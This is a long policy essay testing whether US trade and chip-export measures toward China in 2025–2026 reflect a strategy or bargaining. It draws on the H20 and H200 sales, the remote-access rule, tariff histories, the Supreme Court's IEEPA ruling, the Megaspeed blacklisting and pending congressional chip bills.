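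The sales have been too small to matter much to Nvidia. Selling 20,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each would bring in $600 million, a quarter of which is $150 million. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the three months to late October. Its forecast of $130 billion in total revenue for the following quarter excludes China, according to Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

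For this test, what Washington offered matters more than what Beijing accepted. An offer to relax the limit for a price means the limit was for sale, even if Beijing didn't take the offer. The small deliveries reduce the harm from the policy, but they don't mean that Washington held the limit.

Washington also may not examine the buyers closely. *NYT* (2026), Times of AI's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the Commerce Department cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers. The company had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, which is on a US blacklist. If that is right, the condition that buyers have proper security procedures was not much of an obstacle.

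### The argument for selling

The main argument for selling AI chips to China is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument for years. Fortune (2025) reported his view that controls encourage the growth of Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a version of this argument to defend the H20 sales in July 2025.

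The argument starts with software. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its chips. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and test much of this code, and its engineers have to learn new tools. While Nvidia chips are available, few companies will switch. If Washington bans them, every Chinese company has to switch at once, and Huawei gets guaranteed customers, revenue for research and thousands of engineers reporting faults in its software. Once its system works well, Huawei can sell it abroad too.

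On this view, Washington also loses leverage by refusing to sell, because it can only threaten to cut off a product that China is using. Nvidia also loses money it could spend on its next chip.

Hsu, of the Hudson Institute, gives a different reason to doubt the ban. He argues that as Chinese chips improve, denying China foreign chips works "more like a speed bump than a roadblock". He thinks China's AI companies now depend less on any particular chip than on electricity, cooling, networks and the ability to run large systems, which an H200 does little to improve.

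The dependence argument is defensible, and a government with a long-term plan could adopt it. Doing so would revive the older American policy of letting rivals buy technology a generation or two behind the best.

### The argument against selling

The opposing argument is that computing power is the scarce input to AI and China cannot yet make enough of it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always more about AI than about the chip industry. It estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors and cites forecasts that the number could reach millions by 2030. Advanced chips are easier to restrict than data or expertise because very few factories can make them, while data can be copied and researchers can read each other's papers or change employers.

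With more chips, a company can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users at once. More chips also help an army analyse satellite images or find weaknesses in an enemy's software. The Institute for Progress points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the models that startled Washington in early 2025 largely on H800 and H20 chips that Nvidia had sold legally. Feith (2026), a former technology director at the National Security Council, told a Senate committee in June that export controls were important to preserving America's economic and military advantages.

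People who hold this view also doubt that China will stay dependent on American chips. Beijing has wanted its own chip industry since at least 2014, long before the controls, so it will support Huawei whether or not Nvidia sells in China. American chips would help Chinese AI companies until Huawei can supply them, and Beijing could then shut Nvidia out.

### Where the two arguments meet

Much of the disagreement is about whether an American chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to it. Suppose Chinese AI companies want 300 chips and Chinese factories can make only 100. If Nvidia sells them 50, China has 150 chips instead of 100, and Huawei loses no business because the Chinese factories still sell all of theirs. Now suppose the factories can make 300. Then Nvidia's 50 chips replace 50 Chinese ones, China's total stays the same, and Huawei loses business. The dependence argument therefore gets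 stronger as Chinese production grows.

Beijing's behaviour gives both sides a little support. Its import limits suggest that Chinese officials worry about American chips taking customers from their own industry. But the same limits keep China from becoming very dependent on those chips. Chinese companies also have reason to be wary after the H20 ban, which showed that their supply can be cut off suddenly. Making China dependent would take years of steady sales, but the Trump administration banned one chip and approved a much stronger one within nine months.

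Neither argument explains the fee. It does not reduce a military risk, and it makes Huawei's chips relatively cheaper, which works against the aim of keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's. The fee makes sense if the government wants revenue, or wants to be able to say that it got something for its permission, and both motives fit the bargaining reading.

### The legal objections to charging for a licence

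The 15% share had at least two legal problems. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that clause to a harbour charge on exported cargo. The government called the charge a fee for using the ports, but the Court treated it as a tax because the amount depended on the value of the cargo and not on the services the ship received. A charge of 15% of revenue also depends on the value of the goods rather than on services provided.

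The administration could call the payment a voluntary agreement, since Nvidia was free not to sell, but that is not very convincing when the government controls the only legal way to make the sale. It could argue more convincingly that the H20s came from factories in Asia and might never pass through a US state, in which case the constitutional clause might not apply. The ban on licence fees would still have been a problem.

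The January tariff avoids the most direct form of both objections, because it is formally an import tax, collected by customs when the chip arrives, and BIS charges nothing for the licence. It could still be challenged on other grounds. Section 232 is for imports that threaten national security, and it is odd to apply it to a chip that enters the country for a test and then leaves for China. Someone could also argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, because the chips must pass through the United States on their way to China.

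It is unclear who would bring such a case. The payments harm Nvidia and AMD most directly, but both companies asked for the sales and need the government's approval for each licence. A competitor or a member of Congress would have trouble showing the personal harm that federal courts require. Courts may therefore never examine the payments' weak legal basis. A government with a security plan also had no need to take this legal risk, since it could have approved or refused the H200 without taking any money.

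### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent access abroad to AI chips that it was not allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy thousands of Blackwell chips and let engineers in Beijing train a model on them remotely, without this counting as an export to China.

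The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with remote access by controlling the chips that go into data centres. A seller needs a licence if it knows the data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence.

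"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

so a data centre could provide 757 H100s without a licence but not 758. The same calculation gives 333 of the B200 and 85 of the Rubin. Nvidia sells Rubins in racks of 72, so one full rack is below the threshold and two are well above it.

The threshold is small by the standards of leading AI companies. If the 25,000 processors behind GPT-4 were Nvidia A100s, as outside analysts generally believe, their combined TPP was about 125 million, more than ten times the threshold. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts data centres together if they share work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That arrangement would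 be awkward for training a single large model but workable for running finished ones.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, reasoning that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, since a company such as ByteDance needs many chips to choose videos for users around the world. It will also be hard to police, because a company can use the same chips to train a language model.

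Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions".

The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep supplying its data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one.

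Another part narrows the ways a factory that makes chips to order can show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. BIS had reason to worry about this, because Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to the Institute for Progress.

Finally, BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Kessler had told Congress in July that the rule was not "worth replacing", though he promised further action on chips and AI. The new rule does replace part of it, adding licence requirements for five more countries and for data centres with large Chinese customers, whereas Biden's version required licences for most of the world. BIS also kept its claim to control advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the chips are going.

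China objected at once. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

### What a tightening after a year of sales means

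The remote-access rule fits poorly with the bargaining reading. It brings in no money. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, reports that it came out days before the Shenzhen summit, but Kessler's promise in July suggests that officials had been preparing something for months and did not invent it as a threat for the meeting.

Morrison Foerster sees the rule as part of BIS's progressive expansion of the chip controls since October 2022, though "in fits and starts". That fairly describes the rules on data centres and chip factories, but the H200 sales are too large an exception to count as a pause. Washington cleared Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s, which together have about 130 times the computing power that a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

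A defender of the strategy reading could still argue that the two policies are consistent, since China may buy older chips in quantities that Washington can count, but may not rent the newest ones where Washington can't see who is using them. The pace of Nvidia's products supports this argument, because China's position relative to the best American chip is no better than it was under Biden. In October 2023 the H100 had 6.7 times the computing power of the H20, the best chip that Nvidia then designed for China. The Rubin, which Nvidia has begun shipping, has almost nine times the computing power of the H200.

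But the administration has not adopted that reasoning as a rule. It has not said how far behind China should stay, and the January limit does not change when Nvidia releases a better chip. In January the H200 was being compared with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and one of those, the B200, has only 2.3 times its computing power. The remote-access rule makes no distinction between old and new chips, so a Chinese company may need permission to rent H200s in Malaysia even though it could apply to buy the same chips for use in Beijing.

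Domestic politics may explain the tightening better than either reading. Members of both parties had objected to the H200 sales, and as early as January the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted growing congressional interest in restricting remote access. Morrison Foerster includes predictions of intense congressional oversight in its background to the rule. An administration under that pressure might restrict data centres abroad so that chip sales to China could continue.

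The US could also bargain over the rule. BIS will review licence applications case by case, a more lenient standard than the presumption of refusal for direct sales of Blackwell chips to China. The deadline for existing data centres is five weeks after the truce expires on January 10, so the two governments could easily include it in a new agreement.

For Trump's second term, the H20 and H200 decisions are strong evidence for the bargaining reading, because the administration twice allowed sales of chips it had treated as dangerous and twice asked for a share of the revenue. The continued ban on Blackwell sales and the remote-access rule support the strategy reading, though the rule is only a few weeks old. If BIS enforces the February deadline and publishes its licensing standards, the case for strategy will be considerably stronger. If it postpones the deadline in return for soybean purchases,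 or starts charging data centres for permission, the remote-access rule will become evidence of bargaining, as the H20 ban did.

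## Fourth test: whether measures last

Suppose an American builds a $20 million lamp factory because of a tariff on Chinese lamps. If the tariff adds $5 million a year to the factory's profits, it has to last four years to pay for the investment. If it ends after 34 days, it adds less than half a million dollars. A negotiator who uses tariffs as a threat wants them to be easy to remove, because China has no reason to make a concession unless it expects the United States to lower them in return.

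The strategy reading therefore predicts tariffs that outlast negotiations, and the bargaining reading predicts tariffs that fall when the two sides reach a deal. Checking this requires each measure's announcement date, effective date, later changes and legal basis. Announcements alone can mislead. For example, the 34% tariff announced on April 2, 2025, never applied to Chinese goods at that rate, because Trump raised it before it was due to start. A fair comparison between a tariff from 2018 and one from 2025 also requires looking at both at the same age.

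### The added tariff since 2025

*Presidential 2025 Tariff Actions* (Hammond and Burkhart 2026), from the Congressional Research Service, lists that year's orders with their dates. The table uses those orders and the ones that followed in 2026 to show the tariff that Trump's second administration has added on most Chinese goods, on top of ordinary duties and the tariffs of his first term. The last row counts the days up to December 5, 2026.

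| In force from | Added tariff | Days | Law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4, 2025 | 10% | 28 | IEEPA | Fentanyl tariff begins |
| March 4, 2025 | 20% | 32 | IEEPA | Fentanyl tariff doubles |
| April 5, 2025 | 30% | 4 | IEEPA | 10% minimum for nearly all countries |
| April 9, 2025 | 104% | 1 | IEEPA | China's "reciprocal" rate rises to 84% |
| April 10, 2025 | 145% | 34 | IEEPA | "Reciprocal" rate rises to 125% |
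| May 14, 2025 | 30% | 180 | IEEPA | "Reciprocal" rate falls to 10% after Geneva |
| November 10, 2025 | 20% | 106 | IEEPA | Fentanyl tariff halves after Busan |
| February 24, 2026 | 10% | 150 | Section 122 | Surcharge replaces the IEEPA tariffs |
| July 24, 2026 | 12.5% | 134 so far | Section 301 | Forced-labour tariff replaces the surcharge |

The seven IEEPA rates lasted a median of 32 days. The tariffs lasted longer than any of their rates. Importers paid the fentanyl tariff for 385 days, for example, but its rate went from 10% to 20% and back in that time. The 32-day median is more relevant to a company planning a factory.

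Even the 30% rate, which lasted longest, was officially temporary. Trump suspended the higher tariff for 90 days in May 2025 and for about 90 more in August, then extended the suspension for a year in November. Importers paid the same rate for six months but were never assured of it for more than about three months at a time. Suspending the higher tariff also made it easy for Trump to threaten China with it again, as one would expect if it were a bargaining chip.

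The amounts importers actually paid changed less, because of exemptions and changes in what Americans bought. According to USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate*, duties came to 30.6% of the value of imports from China in 2025 and 22.8% in August 2026. The August figure was still 17 percentage points lower than a year earlier.

### The measures that stayed

The tariffs of Trump's first term also changed while he was negotiating the Phase One deal, but much less often:

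| Chinese goods | First rate | Rate since |
|---|---|---|
| First list, 2018 | 25% from July 6, 2018 | 25% |
| $200 billion list, 2018 | 10% for 228 days | 25% since May 10, 2019 |
| Clothing, shoes and other goods, 2019 | 15% for 166 days | 7.5% since February 14, 2020 |

These rates have lasted more than six years under three administrations, apart from exclusions and Biden's 2024 increases. Age does not explain the difference, because in the first 20 months of each, the tariff on the first list did not change and the added tariff of 2025 changed eight times.

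In Trump's first term, USTR opened six Section 301 investigations and announced tariffs in four of them. One of the four concerned China, and the other three concerned European aircraft subsidies and taxes on digital services. Hammond and Burkhart note that the United States later suspended most of the tariffs in those three cases, some before they took effect. Only the tariffs on China remain. If USTR had meant all four sets of tariffs as leverage, it would probably have given up more of the tariffs on China too.

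Some tariffs from Trump's second term have also lasted. The Section 232 tariff on cars began on April 3, 2025, two days before the 10% minimum tariff. Trump later cut it to 15% for Japan, South Korea and the European Union, but not for China. He doubled the steel tariff to 50% in June 2025, three weeks after the Geneva cuts took effect. The Congressional Research Service still listed both tariffs in August 2026. A company making car parts or steel in the United States has therefore had steadier protection from Chinese imports than one making lamps.

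Export controls have also varied in how long they lasted. Those on chipmaking equipment have been in force since 2022, while the rule on subsidiaries lasted only six weeks and the ban on the H20 chip about three months.

### Threats and uncertainty

In 2025 the administration announced or threatened eight tariff increases aimed at China. Six were the 10% and 20% fentanyl tariffs, the "reciprocal" rates of 34%, 84% and 125%, and an extra 100% tariff that Trump threatened in October after China expanded its rare-earth controls. The other two were tariffs on port cranes and on older-generation chips.

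Four of the eight increases took effect at the announced rate, all by April 10. Trump replaced the 34% rate with a higher one before it began. He dropped the 100% threat and suspended the crane tariff as part of the truce, and USTR postponed the chip tariff until 2027. Eight cases are few, but their timing is informative. Trump carried out his threats in the spring, before China had shown how much damage it could do by withholding rare earths, and none of the increases he announced that autumn has yet raised a tariff.

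The two highest tariff rates Trump imposed, 104% and 145%, lasted 35 days in total. That is more telling than the number of threats he carried out, which cannot settle the test by itself because a negotiator has to carry out some threats to make the others believable.

Economists also measure uncertainty about trade policy directly. Dario Caldara, Matteo Iacoviello and colleagues at the Federal Reserve publish an index based on the share of articles in major newspapers that discuss both trade policy and uncertainty. It rose sharply during the first trade war and went far higher in early 2025, which suggests that the 2025 tariffs were unusually hard to predict. However, the index covers trade policy towards all countries, and it cannot show whether a government created the uncertainty on purpose.

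### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

Two family-owned toy companies brought one of the cases that ended the IEEPA tariffs, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Supreme Court decided it on February 20, 2026. In an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, six of the nine justices held that a president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods does not include a power to tax them.

The majority gave several reasons:

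- IEEPA lists what a president may do in an emergency, such as blocking or prohibiting transactions, and does not mention tariffs or duties.
- When Congress delegates the power to impose tariffs, it does so expressly and with limits.
- The government could not name any other law in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax.
- IEEPA uses the same verb for exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's interpretation would have made the law partly unconstitutional.

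Roberts and two other justices added that Congress would not use vague language to hand over such an economically important power. They objected that a president could make "a dizzying array of modifications at will", and pointed to the repeated changes in the rate on China. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the law was enough to decide the case. In dissent, Brett Kavanaugh argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, and that other laws might justify most of the same tariffs.

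The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the ruling "narrow, but significant". The ruling left the other tariff laws alone. The Court ruled on the meaning of a statute, so Congress could still give presidents the power to impose such tariffs by passing a clear law. Some accounts wrongly say the Court found the tariffs unconstitutional.

The Court did not say how the government should repay the money. In March 2026 a judge at the Court of International Trade ordered refunds with interest for every importer that had paid. The government had collected about $166 billion from more than 330,000 importers, on goods from all countries. Customs said it would need millions of working hours to process the claims by hand, so it built an automated system, which opened on April 20. By July Customs had paid back $81 billion.

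The refunds go to importers, even those that passed the cost on to customers, and some customers have sued for a share. An American manufacturer that expanded because of the tariffs gets nothing, while a competitor that kept importing from China gets its money back. The refunds were therefore worse than an ordinary tariff cut for anyone who had treated the tariffs as lasting protection.

### The replacement tariffs

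The 10% surcharge under Section 122 took effect on February 24, four days after the ruling. In May the Court of International Trade ruled 2–1 that this tariff also exceeded the president's authority, as Almazora reports. The government appealed, and the surcharge remained in effect until its 150-day limit.

The forced-labour tariffs replaced the surcharge at 12:01 a.m. on July 24, the minute it expired, according to EY's *USTR takes final action imposing tariffs on 60 trading partners* (2026). Kagan (2026) wrote in June, in *USTR Announces Proposed Tariff Rates Under Section 301 Forced Labor Investigation*, that the timing matched a general expectation that USTR wanted new tariffs in force before the old ones lapsed.

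From July 24 until the November proposals, Section 301 was the legal basis for a 12.5% added tariff on most Chinese goods. That rate still applies because the excess-capacity tariff is only a proposal. USTR (2026) does not list China among the economies with a lower rate, so China falls under "all other investigated economies". Goods already subject to Section 232 tariffs are exempt, as are some raw materials and products that Americans cannot easily get elsewhere. The 2018 and 2019 tariffs continue to apply separately.

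The forced-labour case did more than fill a gap. USTR charges 10% to economies that ban imports made with forced labour, have promised to do so or have a partial ban. Between June and July, it lowered the rate for five economies, including India, from the proposed 12.5% to 10% after crediting them for steps they had taken. A government could therefore lower its rate by changing its conduct, as one would expect if the stated aim was sincere. But the reward was only 2.5 percentage points, and an economy that did everything USTR asked still paid 10%.

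### Whether the courts caused the breaks

The added tariff has changed eight times since it began. Trump ordered the first six changes by choice, the Supreme Court forced the seventh, and the eighth came when the Section 122 surcharge reached its legal limit. The first six changes weaken an argument that a defender of the strategy reading could make, that Trump wanted lasting tariffs and the courts would not let him have them.

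Lower courts had ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in May and August 2025 but put their decisions on hold, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). By far the largest cut, from 145% to 30%, took effect two weeks before the first of these rulings.

The ruling ended a 20% tariff that might otherwise have lasted at least until the truce expired, so Trump was not solely to blame for that break. But he had accepted much of the legal risk. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before, and for China it would have been safer to have USTR raise the existing Section 301 tariffs, as it did under Biden in 2024. That would have required more procedure and made it harder for Trump to change the rate from one day to the next. After the ruling, he also chose a surcharge of 10%, although Section 122 allowed 15%.

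### Whether rebuilding the tariff shows a lasting purpose

The better defence is that the administration has rebuilt its tariffs each time it lost them. *From IEEPA to Section 301* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes the July action as reimplementing Trump's global tariff regime. To rebuild the tariffs, USTR consulted more than 45 governments, held two rounds of hearings and received over 2,100 public comments on forced labour alone. The new legal basis is also more durable, because USTR can renew Section 301 tariffs.

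But a negotiator who loses a bargaining chip also has good reason to replace it. The tariffs are evidence of strategy only if their purpose lasts as well as their rate, and the official purpose has changed repeatedly. In under two years, the administration has cited fentanyl, trade deficits, the balance of payments, forced labour and excess capacity to justify its added tariffs on China. When it defended the IEEPA tariffs before the Supreme Court, it pointed to revenue and deals, citing projections that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion and that agreements reached because of them could be worth $15 trillion.

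Both governments also treat the 20% ceiling on the new tariffs as negotiated. China's commerce ministry said in July that Washington had "clearly committed" to it, according to Global Times' *China opposes US tariffs under 'forced labor' pretext* (2026). In November a senior US official said that no partner's rate would exceed the cap in its deal with Washington, Almazora reports.

The first 10 percentage points of the added tariff are harder to explain as a bargaining chip. Since February 2025 the added rate has never fallen below 10%, through two truces, a defeat in the Supreme Court and three changes of legal basis or justification. That fits Greer's remark that he "always" expects a higher tariff on China. By contrast, 115 of the 135 percentage points above that floor in April 2025 were gone by mid-May.

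## Fifth test: whether the government acts on one plan

Officials argue in every government, so a quarrel between departments is weak evidence that the government has no plan. How a measure came about is better evidence. When a government has a plan, its agencies usually investigate a problem before they act on it, somebody has the authority to settle their disputes, and officials give the same reason for the measure. A government that is bargaining may also hold hearings and collect evidence, but the timing or content of its measures will depend on its negotiations.

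Formal procedure by itself is therefore weak evidence of a plan. USTR held hearings and read thousands of comments on its 2026 tariffs, yet the rate for China matched one that both governments had already accepted. Speed isn't proof of improvisation either. The subsidiaries rule took effect immediately, with 30 days for public comment afterwards (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but Biden's first chip rule also took effect before the comment period ended.

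### Biden's chip rules

In late August 2022 BIS sent Nvidia and AMD letters requiring licences to sell their best AI chips to China. In a speech in mid-September Sullivan said the aim was the largest possible lead, and on October 7 BIS published a rule that applied to every exporter. BIS explained that China's military could use advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons and plan operations. This reason was narrower than Sullivan's aim but consistent with it. The 2023 and 2024 rules amended the first one and kept its purpose.

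But the process was slow. BIS took a year to close the gap in the first rule that let Nvidia sell the H800. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei and other Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because they expected new controls. BIS did not issue the controls until December.

The AI Diffusion Rule came later still, a week before Trump's inauguration. BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply, so enforcement depended on the Trump administration, which had no part in writing the rule and dropped it two days before the deadline. If the US government considered worldwide licensing essential, it should have started sooner.

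These are failures of timing and foresight. Biden's departments did not publicly contradict each other about the purpose of the controls, although his officials may have kept their disagreements private. For Biden, this test is good but not overwhelming evidence for the strategy reading.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that US authorities suspect of passing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The Information reported that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of them there over two years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). At $30,000 each, that would be about 250,000 chips, though some of the money may have paid for servers. ByteDance and Tencent received about 20,000 H200s in the first sizeable legal deliveries. If the report is right, smuggling through one company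 weakened the chip limit far more than those deliveries did.

Nobody has proved the allegation. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and said last month that it takes its legal obligations "extremely seriously", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation and has asked Commerce for the case, according to New York Times reporting cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

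The order of events matters here:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce begins to investigate Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspect a site and interview the chief executive, Alice Huang |
| November 10, 2026 | Megaspeed is still not on the Entity List |
| November 11 | Axios reports that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room |
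| November 13 | Bessent complains about Commerce on television |
| November 15 | BIS announces the remote-access rule |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| November 23 | Commerce puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |

The first two entries come from a news digest, *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (AiSeek, 2026), and the last comes from *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026).

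In the television interview, Bessent said that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). "War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department. When CNBC asked about the Situation Room, Bessent did not deny the confrontation but said that officials do not repeat conversations held there.

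### Who could have forced a decision

Commerce has less power over the Entity List than Bessent's phrase suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* gives the decision to the End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs and which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. According to the bureau's website, any member agency may recommend a change, and an agency that loses a vote can appeal to higher committees and finally to the president.

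USTR has no seat on the committee that votes on listings. If the Treasury took part, State, Defense and the Treasury had three of the five votes, enough to list Megaspeed over Commerce's objection. Without the Treasury, State and Defense had two of the four votes and needed Energy's. Bessent did not say whether anyone called a vote. Commerce may have used its position as chair to delay a vote, or it may have held up the rule that puts a listing into effect. In either case, the other departments could have taken the dispute to Trump, but it remained unsettled for months.

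Lutnick's side of the story is known mostly from other people. According to Rogelberg, the New York Times reported that Lutnick told senior White House officials that more export restrictions would worsen the trade war, and that he wanted to discuss the matter with Trump. If so, he may have thought he was carrying out the president's policy, since the administration had in effect paused any export control that might upset Beijing, and listing Megaspeed could have upset it. The delay would then be evidence of bargaining, because Commerce would have left a suspected smuggling route open to protect the talks. Axios gave a less flattering account, in which he spent months "undoing" efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable.

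Other companies besides Megaspeed were also affected. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the United States was holding off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms that officials had judged to be security risks. The number of firms makes the pause look more like a policy than a favour to one company.

The official reason for the eventual listing does not explain its date. BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six related or similar companies would divert advanced chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. BIS could probably have cited that risk months earlier, because Commerce had been investigating since 2024. By November 23 the dispute was public, senators were demanding an explanation and the Shenzhen summit was over.

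Bessent's complaint also revealed a disagreement about the limit. He told CNBC that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips better than the H100. But Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, and BIS then wrote a rule to allow it. Bessent may have been comparing computing power, which is the same for both chips, but he still described the president's limit differently from the regulation in force.

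### Who wrote the remote-access rule

Two days after Bessent's interview, BIS attributed its own rule on Chinese access to foreign data centres to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments normally present rules issued under their authority as their own work. The White House may have wanted to show that others had taken over, or Commerce may have wanted to avoid responsibility for a rule it disliked, but it is unclear from the press release which.

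The episode can support the strategy reading. Two bodies close to the president wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip limit, and they produced a detailed rule despite the reported resistance at Commerce, which is how a dispute should end in a government with one plan. The rule also had support outside the executive branch. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale".

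The solution is incomplete, though, because BIS still runs the licensing. According to the New York Times account that Rogelberg summarises, Trump officials had approached Oracle, the American cloud company, about cancelling a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent. Kessler, the head of BIS, said that Lutnick had concerns because cancelling would halt the shipment of 100,000 advanced chips. A lease of that size would be far above the new rule's threshold, so Oracle would need a licence from Kessler's bureau. Through licensing, Commerce can still decide much of the rule's effect, even if the Treasury wrote it.

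### Nvidia's influence

Nvidia has had unusually direct access to the president. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. On November 22 Trump urged the company to bring him back. The board voted unanimously to do so the next day, after an assessment that involved senior US officials (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Days earlier, its chair had said that the board "does not intend" to reinstate him (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

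Trump also commented on the legal questions, which matters for export controls. He said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and did not regard his return as a security risk, though he wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance. Prosecutors are still examining possible chip smuggling. They have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not as the focus of the cases, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). A president who wanted licensing decisions to rest on evidence would have had good reason to wait for those cases before speaking.

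Neither reading fully explains company influence. If a company persuades officials to delay a blacklisting, the United States gets no concession from China in return, so the delay is not a bargain in the sense used here. It is not a response to Chinese industrial policy either, unless the company has convinced officials that selling more chips is the better strategy. Huang has argued this for years. Nvidia also loses some of these disputes, including those over Blackwell sales and remote access.

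### Congress and its chip bills

Congress has been more consistent than the administration, at least on the direction of policy. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, ten months before BIS acted on the same problem. In July Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so members often attach measures that might not pass on their own.

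*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval needed before leaders could attach three chip bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg. As of December 5, the provisions are not law. Both houses still have to pass the combined text, and Trump has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto.

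The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it became law this month, Trump could not offer those chips to Xi before mid-2028 without another act of Congress. The act would not end the H200 sales. Opponents include Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, who calls for a defence bill without chip controls in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* because he thinks the controls would harm the American industry.

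A ban would make that part of US policy more predictable, but Congress would deserve the credit. Legislators normally have little reason to write into law a limit that they trust the president to keep. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) would have written the End-User Review Committee's voting rules into law, with one vote for each member agency. Such a law might have made it harder for Commerce to delay the Megaspeed listing.

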